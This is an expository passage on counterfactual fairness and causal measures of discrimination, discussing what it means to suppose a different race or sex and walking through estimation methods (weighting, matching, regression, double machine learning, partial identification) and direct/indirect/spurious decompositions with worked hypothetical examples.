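The police data came from stops in New York in 2014. Khademi and colleagues compared men recorded as Black-Hispanic with white men, 7,593 records in all, and asked whether the stop led to an arrest. FACE showed bias: the odds of arrest were 1.31 times as high for Black-Hispanic men, with a p-value of 0.03. FACT, averaged over the Black-Hispanic men, showed no significant difference under any of the four methods:

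| Matching method | Odds ratio for arrest | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbour, close matches only | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| Mahalanobis distance, close matches only | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| Full matching | 1.17 | 0.36 |

Khademi and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because FACE and FACT average over different people. That is possible, since about two thirds of the men in the sample were white and FACE therefore mostly describes white men. But the estimates do not show that the two effects differ. One FACT estimate is larger than the FACE estimate, and the others are too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size. The FACT results are better read as inconclusive than as a finding of no bias. Both measures cover only men whom the police had already stopped, so neither includes bias in the decision to stop them.

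Another problem with treating these estimates as ζ is that Khademi and colleagues adjusted for all the other features in the data, including mediators such as weekly working hours. They acknowledge in a footnote that their estimates are therefore likely to be direct effects, which leave out any effects of sex or race through those features. In the made-up firm, adjusting for job grade would give $4,000 instead of $12,000.

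Adjusting for a mediator can even create a difference where ζ is zero. Kusner and colleagues warn that comparing people with the same record can show an effect even when a predictor is counterfactually fair, because those people differ in unobserved factors. Ana and a man in her grade differ in this way, so under the fair pay formula 30 + 8(G − S), she gets $62,000 and he gets $54,000. An analyst who compared men and women within grades would conclude that the formula costs men $8,000.

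According to the same footnote, adjustment may be unnecessary for gender and race, because other recorded features are unlikely to cause them. If that were enough to guarantee ignorability in these samples, the total effects for FACE and FACT would both equal the observed gap, so they could not differ.

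## What it means to suppose a group had a different race or sex

Every calculation so far has assumed that phrases like "if the women had been men" have a definite meaning. Some statisticians and philosophers doubt this, especially for race. Others accept it but doubt that such hypothetical comparisons tell us much about discrimination. The assumption is still common. For example, the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) treats measuring discrimination as asking what would have happened to a nonwhite person had they been white.

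An argument from ζ to discrimination needs three premises:

1. There is a fact about what the group's average outcome would have been if its members had belonged to the other group.
2. In the model, the protected attribute is separate from the things it causes.
3. If the difference is not zero, someone has wronged the group.

Suppose an engineering firm pays everyone $20,000 a year plus $2,000 for each year of schooling, and pays white employees another $3,000. Its white employees average 16 years of schooling and its Black employees 13, so their average salaries are $55,000 and $46,000. Race caused two years of the three-year difference in schooling, because schools steered Black pupils into less demanding classes and they left earlier. The third year is due to family wealth, which differs between the groups but does not depend on the child's own race. This makes schooling a mediator and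 family wealth a confounder. If the Black employees had been white, they would have averaged 15 years of schooling and a salary of $53,000, so ζ is $7,000, while the observed gap is $9,000.

### Whether race can be a cause

The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation", as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) recount in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* On this view, only things an experimenter could in principle change count as causes, and nobody can run an experiment that changes an engineer's race.

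It's clear what an experiment that made people smoke would be, even though no ethics board would allow it, so being unable to change people's race in practice would be a weak objection on its own. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, gives a better reason to care about manipulation. An experiment distinguishes causes from mere evidence by changing one thing about people and leaving the rest alone. If nobody could be white without also being different in every other respect, we couldn't tell whether race lowered the engineers' pay or was merely evidence of low pay.

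Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, holds that an imagined intervention is enough for a causal claim. According to *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), this position allows causal claims even about the moon, as long as they are framed as hypothetical interventions.

For race, there may be too many imaginable interventions. Weinberger mentions changing a person's appearance, changing how others see them, and changing whether they live in a society with racial disparities. These would have different effects. At the engineering firm, changing Black employees' race at birth would raise their pay by $7,000. Changing what the firm believes about their race on the day it sets salaries would raise it by only $3,000, because that would be too late to affect their schooling.

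In 2011 Greiner and Rubin proposed studying only what a decision-maker perceives, which researchers can change. In a 2004 experiment that Weinberger discusses, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names that people associate with Black or white applicants, and counted the callbacks. They chose the names using birth certificates and a survey, and left out names such as Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American but which respondents did not perceive that way. The two potential outcomes in such a study are an employer's responses to the same application under two different names, so nobody's race has to change.

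Even someone who accepts the slogan can therefore accept one version of ζ, which is how much more, on average, the firm would have paid its Black employees if it had taken them to be white. This amount is $3,000, and it leaves out the effect of race on schooling, which happened before the firm perceived anyone. Researchers could study teachers' perceptions in the same way, but they would need a separate experiment for each earlier decision.

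Changing a name may also change more than perceived race. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, imagines a prosecutor reading a file that contains only a name, DeShawn or Connor. The prosecutor may infer a neighbourhood and a criminal record as well as a race. An employer might guess the quality of an applicant's school. In that case, an experiment that changes only the name does not isolate the effect of race from that of schooling, and it is not obvious that it should.

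### Whether schooling is an effect of race or part of it

Causal models assume modularity, meaning that an analyst can change one mechanism without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this fails for social categories. A model with arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass and to belief in the Pope's infallibility implies that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a temple while Catholicism otherwise stayed the same. But Mass is part of what Catholicism is, not an effect of it, just as its being August does not cause it to be summer. They think the same is true of sex and subject choice, so it is unclear to them why anyone assessing Berkeley's admissions should care how women would fare if women and men applied to study mathematics equally often.

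Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use an example about earlobes to argue that social patterns are part of a category such as race or sex. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but we don't need a special concept of earlobe discrimination. We would need one if schools steered children with attached earlobes away from mathematics. The example shows why race and sex deserve protection when earlobes do not. But a trait could deserve protection because of its effects or because of its parts, so the example doesn't show whether schooling is an effect of race and sex or part of them.

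*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) distinguishes three views of race. Essentialists think that races rest on inherited biological features, sceptics think that races do not exist, and constructivists think that history and power created races as social categories. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that perhaps only the biological view lets a model switch someone's race like any other variable, and that this view is scientifically outdated. Their objection is partly misdirected, because they wrongly describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about the person the same. But their question of how anyone knows what depends on race still needs an answer.

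The same problem arises when researchers study perceived race instead. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) argues that perceiving someone as Black often includes beliefs about their income or criminal record. Researchers who hold those beliefs constant may remove part of the effect they want to measure.

The best reply is that schooling may be part of race, but we can still make causal claims about race. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) compare race to colour. A bird that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object both because it is crimson and because it is red. Redness causes the pecking even though nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade. Red and crimson belong in two models with different levels of detail, and modularity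 has to hold only within each model. Race would then be a coarse description of someone's ancestry, appearance, schooling and so on, and changing it would mean changing enough of those details.

For this to work, different ways of making the change must have roughly the same effect. Race may not meet this condition. Changing Greg to Jamal on a résumé and changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, would both change the applicant's likely race, but they might change the chance of an interview by different amounts. Mossé and colleagues regard this as largely an empirical question, but concede that deciding which details to change is partly a moral choice.

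Leavitt reaches a similar conclusion more directly. Membership of a race depends on actual or presumed descent, so a white person with the schooling typical of Black people is unusual but still white. Write y for a decision-maker's response and v for a person's other characteristics. An analyst can then define either of two effects:

all-else-equal effect = average of [y(white, v) − y(Black, v)], with the same v on both sides

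within-race effect = average of y(white, v) over white people's v − average of y(Black, v) over Black people's v

The within-race effect and the all-else-equal effect are both causal, because both compare the same decision-makers' responses to different people. The choice between them can change the finding. In Leavitt's reanalysis of an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates under the within-race effect but showed no detectable preference under the all-else-equal effect.

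At the engineering firm, "if they had been white" now has three possible meanings:

| What changes for the Black employees | Average schooling | Average salary | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the race that the firm perceives | 13 years | $49,000 | $3,000 |
| Race, and schooling as an effect of race | 15 years | $53,000 | $7,000 |
| Race, with schooling as part of race | 16 years | $55,000 | $9,000 |

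Counting schooling as part of race raises ζ to the full observed gap. The Black employees now receive the schooling white employees typically have, so it no longer matters that family wealth caused the third year. The constructivist objection therefore still allows a version of ζ in which everything that makes up race changes together. It undermines the $7,000, which depends on a boundary between race and schooling, and it also undermines any division of ζ into direct and indirect effects.

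Even this version fails if nobody can list what has to change. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics commissioned a play in which actors of the opposite sex copied Hillary Clinton's and Donald Trump's words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male "Clinton" less than the original. This is poor evidence that sex made no difference, because people react differently to the same smile from a man and a woman. A fairer test would change the gestures too, but Weinberger doubts there is a clear point at which to stop making changes. A salary formula with a few recorded inputs is much easier to handle.

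### Whether a difference is a wrong

If the engineering firm stopped paying white employees the extra $3,000, it would pay everyone the same for each year of schooling. But if schooling is treated as an effect of race, ζ would still be $4,000, even though the firm never controlled the schools. Weinberger makes a similar point about a candidate whom an employer turned down last week. Asking whether the employer discriminated is different from asking whether she would have got the job if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race, since in that life she might never have applied.

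ζ can also leave out wrongs. The $7,000 excludes the year of schooling that was due to family wealth, but racism may be the reason for the difference in wealth. Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, draw a causal diagram for the United States in which slavery and Jim Crow affect childhood circumstances without passing through the child's own race.

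The firm's defence depends on whether schooling is an effect of race or part of what race is. If it is an effect, the firm can say that schools caused the remaining $4,000. If it is part of race, paying by schooling is already paying partly by race, and the firm has to argue that schooling is a fair basis for pay, which no causal estimate can settle.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that a counterfactual difference alone is not enough to establish discrimination, because calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it. Establishing discrimination also requires an account of what a category such as race or sex is and a moral theory of fair treatment.

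Choosing whom to compare someone with can involve a moral judgement before any calculation. In the *Bostock* case, which Mossé and colleagues discuss, an employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority of the US Supreme Court compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

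Weinberger replies that the law still needs counterfactuals, because without them it could not distinguish an employer who rejects people for their race from one who simply dislikes them. That seems right, but the counterfactual is then only part of the case. ζ can still measure the size of a disadvantage, in whichever sense of "had they been white" the analyst has chosen. Blaming the firm requires a further argument about what it controlled and whether it had a good reason.

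### Changing schooling instead of race

Jackson and VanderWeele ask how much smaller the gap would be if a mediator had the same distribution in both groups. This avoids supposing that anyone had a different race, and they take no side on whether race is a cause. At the engineering firm, giving the Black employees the white employees' distribution of schooling would remove $6,000 of the $9,000 gap.

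They applied the method to American men aged 42 to 44 whom a national survey had followed since 1979. The Black-white gap in log hourly wages was −0.41, so Black men earned about a third less per hour than white men. They used scores on a military entrance test to represent education, and adjusted for childhood socioeconomic status, which affects both scores and wages.

| What the intervention equalises | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
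|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood status | −0.41 | −0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores, among men with the same childhood status | −0.30 | −0.11 | 65% |
| Childhood status and test scores | −0.41 | −0.11 | 74% |
| Test scores alone | −0.41 | −0.14 | 66% |

The 65% reduction applies only to the gap between men of the same childhood status and ignores the part due to unequal childhoods. Equalising test scores alone would remove an estimated two thirds of the whole gap. This estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so the remaining gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.34 to 0.06. It also assumes that the researchers measured everything that affects both test scores and wages.

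Equalising education, like changing race, can mean more than one thing. When Jackson and VanderWeele equalised years of schooling instead of test scores, the gap shrank by 27% rather than 66%. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that imagining a world with equalised circumstances tells us whether a practice is discriminatory in this one. That is a fair objection to using these figures as evidence against an employer, but not to using them to decide whether better schools would narrow the gap.

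### Starting from a different outcome

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, instead hold race fixed, suppose that the person had received a different outcome, and ask what would explain it. This backtracking counterfactual changes only the unobserved factors and leaves every equation in the model unchanged, so it does not require modularity.

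In one example, a firm offers a job to every majority applicant but only to minority applicants whose qualifications exceed a threshold. Suppose qualifications in both groups follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 0. The qualifications that would get a majority applicant an offer average 0, compared with about 0.8 for a minority applicant. This comparison shows that the two groups have different opportunities, and it doesn't require changing anyone's group.

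By the same reasoning, a white employee at the engineering firm needs 16 years of schooling to earn $55,000, and a Black employee needs 17.5. This difference restates the firm's $3,000 supplement in years of schooling. It isn't an estimate of ζ, because it doesn't measure what Black employees would have earned had they been white.

The method still requires a moral decision about which characteristics count as a person's opportunities. Bynum and colleagues simulated hiring in which one age group had lower scores on a qualification, perhaps because of unequal access to training. When they counted that qualification as an opportunity, no algorithm met their standard of equal opportunity, not even one that predicted at random. Meeting it would have required changing whatever made the qualifications unequal. Bynum and colleagues also tried four predictors on the law school data that Kusner and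 colleagues had used. All four failed when entrance-test scores counted as an opportunity, including one built to satisfy the 2017 definition.

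## Estimating the outcome a group would have had

Deciding what changes when a group's race or sex changes defines the counterfactual mean, but the analyst still has to estimate it. No dataset contains it, so the estimate has to come from other people's outcomes or from giving some of the group's own records more weight than others. Both approaches need assumptions, and the analyst can check only some of them against data.

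### Four assumptions

Write X for the recorded confounders. Khademi and colleagues rely on standard assumptions, which for the counterfactual mean of group s amount to these four:

1. Consistency: people in group s' actually had the outcome Y(s').
2. No unmeasured confounding: among people with the same X, members of both groups would have had the same average outcome in group s'.
3. Overlap: every kind of person in group s also exists in group s'.
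4. No interference: one person's group does not affect anyone else's outcome. (Sellers who compete for a limited number of listings break this assumption.)

Now take the people in group s with characteristics x. Without unmeasured confounding, they would have averaged as much in group s' as the people in s' who share those characteristics. Overlap ensures that such people exist, and consistency and no interference let us read their average off the data. Averaging over the characteristics of group s gives

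E[Y(s') | S = s] = Σₓ E[Y | X = x, S = s'] × P(X = x | S = s)

In the city and country example, X is where people live, and group 2's counterfactual mean is $60,000 × 0.4 + $40,000 × 0.6 = $48,000. X should not include mediators, such as job grade at the made-up firm.

Overlap is the easiest of the four to check. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, point out that a comparison averaged over group s needs overlap on one side only, so group s' can include kinds of people whom group s lacks. But Gao and Feng's definition of an ε-fair intervention involves comparisons in both directions, so it needs overlap on both sides.

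Khademi and colleagues concede that data cannot fully verify the absence of unmeasured confounding. They also assume that group membership comes in only one version, and they call this assumption trivially satisfied. That claim seems doubtful for race, since different ways of changing someone's apparent race may have different effects.

### Importance weighting

The marketplace's software puts 60% of the visits to men's listings in category A, but only 30% of the visits to women's. To estimate what the women would have earned as men, give each of the women's visits the weight

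w(c) = P(category c | men) / P(category c | women)

The weight is 0.6/0.3 = 2 in A and 0.4/0.7 = 0.571 in B. The weighted average of the women's revenue is therefore 0.3 × 2 × $2.00 + 0.7 × 0.571 × $1.00 = $1.60 a visit. This is the correct answer, and calculating it doesn't require the men's revenue.

Weighting is unnecessary for the current software because, without confounding, $1.60 is what the men earn. It is useful when a candidate program has little or no data on one group. The numerator of the ratio then comes from the candidate program and the denominator from the program that produced the records. For the replacement that would put 50% of men's visits in A, the weights on the women's existing visits are 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 and 0.5/0.7 = 0.714. The estimate is $1.50, which the marketplace gets without running the replacement.

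Gao and Feng designed their method for this situation. In their simulations, one of 30 programs is already running, and the other 29 together may use at most √T of the T samples, which is 100 if T is 10,000.

The method requires the analyst to know how the category depends on sex under each program. It also requires that sex affect revenue only through the variables that the weights cover. For example, if buyers paid men $2.50 a visit in A, the men would average $1.90, but the estimate from the women's weighted records would still be $1.60.

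Large weights make the estimate unstable. If the software put only 1% of women's visits in A, each of those visits would get a weight of 60. A sample of 100 women's visits would contain one of them on average, but 37% of samples would contain none and 26% would contain two or more. The estimate would be about $0.40 with none, $1.60 with one and $2.80 with two.

Skewed outcomes have a similar effect even when the weights are moderate. With the original 30%, if A averages $2.00 a visit because one visit in a hundred leads to a $200 sale, a sample of 1,000 women's visits would contain about three such sales. One sale more or fewer would change the estimated counterfactual mean by $0.40 and ζ by $0.20, which is as large as the fairness threshold in that example.

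Gao and Feng limit the instability by clipping, or dropping every record whose weight exceeds a cutoff. This makes the estimate steadier but biased. With 1% of women's visits in A, the true ζ is $0.59. A cutoff of 10 would remove every visit in A and give an estimate of about −$0.59, so a disadvantage would appear as an advantage of about the same size.

Gao and Feng choose the cutoff to keep the bias below half of a set tolerance. They halve the tolerance in each round of their algorithm, so they clip less as data accumulate. A guarantee like this needs outcomes with a known maximum. If the largest sale is $200, a tolerance of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 still allows a bias of up to $0.10 a visit.

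Weighting can also deal with confounders. In this case the analyst starts from the records of group s' and makes them resemble group s, using

r(x) = P(X = x | S = s) / P(X = x | S = s')

Group 1 has 80% of its members in the city and group 2 has 40%, so members of group 1 get a weight of 0.5 in the city and 3 in the country. Their weighted average is 0.8 × 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 3 × 40 = 48, as before. These weights become extreme when nearly everyone with a particular characteristic belongs to group s.

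### Matching

Matching pairs each person in group s with the most similar person in group s' and averages the partners' outcomes:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ Y of person i's match, summed over the n people in group s

Of five people in group 2, two live in the city and three in the country. Their matches in group 1 earn 60, 60, 40, 40 and 40, an average of 48.

Exact matches quickly become rare as the number of characteristics grows. Khademi and colleagues found none in the Adult census data, so they matched people on a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with given characteristics belongs to a given group. Before matching, the average scores of women and men were 3.35 standard deviations apart. Nearest-neighbour matching reduced the difference to 0.0009, but it matched 13,330 women to only 4,922 men, so each man was matched to almost three women on average. People with equal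 scores can still differ in age or occupation, and matching does not adjust for unrecorded characteristics.

Even very large datasets can lack comparable people in the two groups. Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021), in *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, examined the pay records of 1.7 million employees in Switzerland. They found that 89% of women in the private sector and 70% in the public sector had no comparable man on at least one recorded determinant of pay. They estimated the pay gap between comparable men and women in 180 ways, varying the estimator, the pay equation, the sector and the rule for dropping women without comparable men. Their preferred method matches exactly on a few important characteristics and uses a propensity score for the rest. It gave a smaller gap than the usual linear method, by 23% in the private sector and 50% in the public sector.

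These gaps are not estimates of ζ, because the characteristics included mediators such as management position. But the same choices would affect an estimate of ζ.

The smaller figures aren't necessarily better, because they partly reflect the removal of women who have no male counterpart, and those women may differ from the rest. In the Swiss private sector, 23% of women but under 3% of men work in occupations that are more than three quarters female. If pay is most unequal for the women without a counterpart, dropping them hides the greatest inequality. Flachaire and Picard describe dropping people as either assuming that they face no disadvantage or changing the population being studied. They add that researchers have no agreed rule for where to set the cutoff.

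### Outcome regression

Outcome regression learns from group s' how outcomes depend on X, then predicts what members of group s would have had. If m(x) is the fitted average outcome in group s' for people with characteristics x,

estimate = average of m(X) over the people in group s

Economists have long used a linear version, the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, and it is the usual method that Strittmatter and Wunsch criticise.

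Regression gives an estimate even where group s' has no comparable people, but that estimate may be wrong. Suppose a firm's men are all aged 25 to 45 and earn $1,000 more with each year of age, while a fifth of its women are 60. A straight line fitted to the men predicts that a 60-year-old man would earn $15,000 more than a 45-year-old man. If men's pay would level off at 45, the line overestimates the women's counterfactual mean by $3,000. An analyst could not detect this error from the men's records. A more flexible curve would fit the men better, but its prediction for 60-year-olds would still be a guess.

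A common shortcut is to fit one regression to everyone and treat the coefficient for group membership as the effect. In the city and country example, a regression on group and place gives $3,560, which differs from group 2's average loss of $2,600, group 1's average gain of $4,200 and the whole population's average of $3,400. Flachaire and Picard show that the coefficient gives extra weight to places where the groups are most evenly mixed, and that in some cases it matches no sensible counterfactual.

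### Combining regression and weights

The doubly robust estimator starts with the regression's predictions and uses weights to correct them:

estimate = average of m(X) over group s + average of r(X) × (Y − m(X)) over group s'

This estimator gives the right answer in large samples if either the regression or the weights are right. If the analyst leaves place out of the regression, it predicts $56,000 for everybody, which is $4,000 too low for members of group 1 in the city and $16,000 too high for those in the country. In thousands of dollars, the correction is 0.8 × 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 × (−16) = −8, which brings the estimate back to $48,000. If the regression is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero in each place, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If both leave out place, the estimate stays at $56,000.

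Machine learning can estimate m and r without assuming linear relationships, but flexible methods often have some bias, and their errors shrink slowly as the sample grows. Double machine learning, which Chernozhukov and colleagues developed in 2018, reduces the effect of these errors in two ways. It uses a formula like the one above, in which the error in the estimate is roughly the product of the two models' errors, so two errors of 10% leave one of about 1%. It also fits the models on one part of the sample and applies them to another, then rotates the parts and averages the results. This prevents a model from appearing accurate only because it was fitted to the same people it is predicting.

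The formula has to suit the quantity being estimated. In simulations with up to 8,000 observations, Flachaire and Picard tried a version that corrects a single regression fitted to both groups. It was suitable for some comparisons, but for a counterfactual mean like this one, its confidence intervals narrowed around a slightly wrong value as the sample grew, so they contained the true value less often.

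Extreme weights remain a problem, and better data can make them worse, because the more accurately a model predicts group membership, the fewer people there are who could belong to either group. The economist Neumark proposed comparing each group with the average outcome of everyone, in both groups, who shares its characteristics. This avoids extreme weights, but the result is not ζ. If the effect of membership is the same for everyone, the result also shrinks towards zero as the characteristics predict membership better. Flachaire and Picard give the example of hair length, which has no bearing on pay but helps to predict sex, so including it would make the measured gap smaller.

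### When the assumptions fail

Sometimes the data only narrow the counterfactual mean to a range. Suppose 80% of a group have counterparts who average $50,000, the other 20% have none, and nobody earns less than $20,000 or more than $120,000. The counterfactual mean must then lie between $44,000 (0.8 × $50,000 + 0.2 × $20,000) and $64,000 (0.8 × $50,000 + 0.2 × $120,000). Without a maximum salary, there would be no upper bound.

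Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, calculate ranges when there may be hidden confounders. Their method samples many causal models that fit both the data and a given graph, and reports the interval that contains 95% of the answers. They applied it to COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. Had the defendants over 30 been younger, their chance of a high score would have been between 3 and 45 percentage points higher, leaving out any effect through the charge or their criminal record. This interval settles the direction of the effect for this group but leaves its size very uncertain. The method works only for categories, so an analyst would have to sort salaries into bands.

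The range also depends on the graph. Rho and colleagues inferred a graph with no causal path from race to the COMPAS score, so ζ for race is exactly zero, and hidden shared causes account for the whole 25-point difference between African-American defendants and others.

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) resample the data many times, run an algorithm that searches for plausible graphs, and repeat the fairness calculation under each one. In a simulated example, they measured the share of people whose prediction would change from unfavourable to favourable if their protected attribute changed. Without any background knowledge, the average was 20.5%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 60%. When they specified that nothing else in the data could cause the attribute, the average rose to 57.9%, with an interval from 50% to 66.7%. The first interval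 is more informative than its average, which seems to mix graphs in which the attribute has a large effect with graphs in which it has none.

Valério and colleagues also trained models on the court records behind the COMPAS dispute, specifying that race, age and sex come before all other variables. Of the white defendants whom one model predicted would not reoffend, about 27% (interval 24.5% to 29.1%) would get the opposite prediction if they were African-American. This predictor is different from the COMPAS score, but much of the difference from Rho and colleagues' estimate of zero probably comes from the graphs. Valério and colleagues assume that there are no hidden variables, so they must treat any association between race and criminal record as an effect of race. Their narrow interval does not account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

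Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In the city and country example, suppose an unrecorded skill raises pay by $10,000 and, among people living in the same place, is 20 percentage points more common in group 1. Group 2's counterfactual mean would then be $2,000 too high, and ζ would be $600 instead of $2,600. A difference of 26 points would reduce ζ to zero. The analyst can consider whether a difference that large is believable.

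Khademi and colleagues ran a similar check on their matched pairs. One of their estimates for women in the Adult data stayed statistically significant until a hidden factor could multiply the odds of being female by 4.5 between two matched people. The estimates from the other methods were even more robust. The check means little for their police results, which were not significant even before allowing for a hidden factor.

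*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) derives worst-case bounds that also work for continuous outcomes. The analyst chooses a number Γ that limits how strongly hidden factors may be associated with the protected attribute, where Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. In simulated data, the direct effect of the attribute on an ordinary model's predictions lay between 0.06 and 0.14. The method requires the worst case to stay within a user-set threshold. This model would pass with a threshold of 0.15 and fail with one of 0.05, while a threshold of 0.10 would be inconclusive.

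### Comparing the interval with ε

Sampling error calls for the same treatment. Researchers usually ask whether a confidence interval includes zero, rather than whether it lies inside ±ε. The two questions can have different answers, as these made-up results for the marketplace show, with ε at $0.20 a visit:

| Estimate of ζ | 95% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Within the threshold? |
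|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | $0.01 to $0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| $0.10 | −$0.15 to $0.35 | No | Undecided |
| $0.30 | $0.24 to $0.36 | Yes | No |

If we tested only whether the difference is zero, the program in the top row would fail over two cents. The program in the middle row would pass, even though its sellers might be losing $0.35 a visit. A company could make this test easier to pass by collecting less data.

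Gao and Feng's algorithm avoids this. It accepts a program as fair only if the estimate plus or minus a margin lies within ±ε, in both directions. It rejects a program if the whole range lies outside ±ε, and keeps collecting data on the rest. The margin starts at 1.5 and halves each round. In their hardest simulation, ε was 0.03, so no program could pass before the seventh round. Every algorithm they tried in that simulation often picked the wrong program.

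Testing a program close to the threshold takes a lot of data. The replacement software has a ζ of $0.10, so the marketplace must estimate ζ to within $0.10 to show that the software passes. If revenue has a standard deviation of $15 a visit, a direct comparison of men's and women's averages would take about 170,000 visits from each group.

However, more visits would not reduce the uncertainty from hidden confounding. If a sensitivity analysis gave a range of $0.05 to $0.25 for ζ even with unlimited data, the marketplace would have to narrow it by measuring the missing confounder or arguing that confounding as strong as the analysis allowed is implausible.

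## Direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap

Even a precise estimate of ζ combines effects that people may judge differently. *Causal Fairness Analysis* describes a hypothetical firm where women do their jobs better than men, but the executive who sets salaries has a subconscious bias towards men. The bias lowers each woman's salary by exactly as much as her better work raises it, so her salary would be the same if she were a man. ζ is therefore zero, even though the firm pays women less than men for equally good work.

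A large ζ can also arise through a causal path that people accept. At Berkeley, sex affected admission mostly through choice of department. *Causal Fairness Analysis* suggests that society may be at fault for steering women away from some departments, even if the university is not. Anyone who takes that view needs to know how much of the gap arose through other paths.

### Four averages and three effects

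Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, divide the observed gap into three parts. The direct part doesn't pass through any mediator, the indirect part does, and the spurious part comes from confounders. (Economists have long divided wage gaps too, but their usual method doesn't separate mediators from confounders.)

Suppose a firm pays $8,000 more for each job grade, $500 more for each year of age, and $2,000 more to men than to women of the same grade and age. Being a man raises an employee's job grade by half a step on average. The men are also ten years older than the women on average, because the firm hired few women until recently. Age does not affect grade.

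Write M for the mediators, here job grade, and Y(1, M(0)) for what someone would earn if the firm paid them as a man but they had the grade they would reach as a woman. The calculation needs four averages, in thousands of dollars:

- women's actual pay: E[Y | S = 0] = 45
- women with men's treatment but their own grades: E[Y(1, M(0)) | S = 0] = 47
- women as men altogether: E[Y(1) | S = 0] = 51
- men's actual pay: E[Y | S = 1] = 56

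Zhang and Bareinboim define the effects as differences in probability and then extend them to averages. For the women, the counterfactual direct, indirect and spurious effects are

DE = E[Y(1, M(0)) | S = 0] − E[Y | S = 0] = 47 − 45 = 2

IE = E[Y(1, M(0)) | S = 0] − E[Y(1) | S = 0] = 47 − 51 = −4

SE = E[Y(1) | S = 0] − E[Y | S = 1] = 51 − 56 = −5

IE and SE are negative because they run in the opposite direction from DE. IE starts with the women as men altogether and gives them back their own grades. To get the observed gap, add and subtract the two middle averages:

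56 − 45 = (47 − 45) + (51 − 47) + (56 − 51)

observed gap = DE − IE − SE = 2 + 4 + 5 = 11

The middle averages cancel whatever the firm's equations are, so the formula always holds. Leaving out the last bracket gives the counterfactual mean difference:

ζ(1,0) = 51 − 45 = DE − IE = 6

So ζ is the sum of the direct and indirect parts, and the spurious part is the rest of the observed gap. From here on, each part has the sign that makes the three add up to the gap, so the indirect part is 4 and the spurious part is 5.

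"Spurious" means only that sex did not cause this part of the gap. The gap is still real, and someone may still be to blame for it. At this firm, the $5,000 comes from its own past hiring. Zhang and Bareinboim give the example of a company that hires only people with more education, in a society where education makes people less religious. Religious people do worse even though the company ignores religion, and in a simulation the whole gap was spurious. Whether they have a complaint depends on whether the job needs the education.

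### The order of the changes

The calculation above changed the women's treatment first and their grades second. In a linear model like this one, the order makes no difference. Suppose instead that the extra pay for men is larger in higher grades, so that women with men's grades but women's treatment would average 48. Changing grades first would then give an indirect part of 3 and a direct part of 3, instead of 4 and 2, but ζ would still be 6.

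*Causal Fairness Analysis* proposes averaging the two orders, which gives 2.5 for the direct part and 3.5 for the indirect part. But the extra $1,000 arises only when treatment and grade change together, so splitting it equally is a convention. A firm and its critics could each choose the order that suits them, so it seems safer to report both orders.

### Estimating the parts

Nobody observes women with men's treatment and women's grades. If there are no hidden confounders, Zhang and Bareinboim show that the data still determine the average. With X for the recorded confounders, here age,

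E[Y(1, M(0)) | S = 0] = Σ E[Y | X = x, M = m, S = 1] × P(X = x, M = m | S = 0)

where the sum covers every combination of age and grade. In words, take men's average pay at each combination and weight it by how common that combination is among the women.

Splitting ζ into direct and indirect parts requires an assumption that estimating ζ does not, namely that no unrecorded factor affects both grade and pay. If a factor such as ability affects both, the estimate of ζ could still be correct, but some of the direct part could be counted as indirect, or the reverse.

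In *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis*, Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues (2024) divided a gap in loan approvals using records of 466,566 home loans in Washington State. Approval rates for Asian and other applicants differed by only 0.5 percentage points. The direct part was 3.0 points in favour of non-Asian applicants, but an indirect part of −0.9 and a spurious part of −1.7 offset most of it. These figures depend on how the researchers classified the variables. They treated loan type as a confounder, but if an applicant's race affects which loans a lender offers, some of the part they counted as spurious is indirect.

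*Causal Fairness Analysis* gives a dollar example from 2018 census data on US government employees. Men earned $14,000 a year more than women. The direct part was $9,980 (95% margin ± $1,049), and the indirect part, through family status, education and work, was $5,126. Together they make ζ for the women about $15,100, more than the observed gap.

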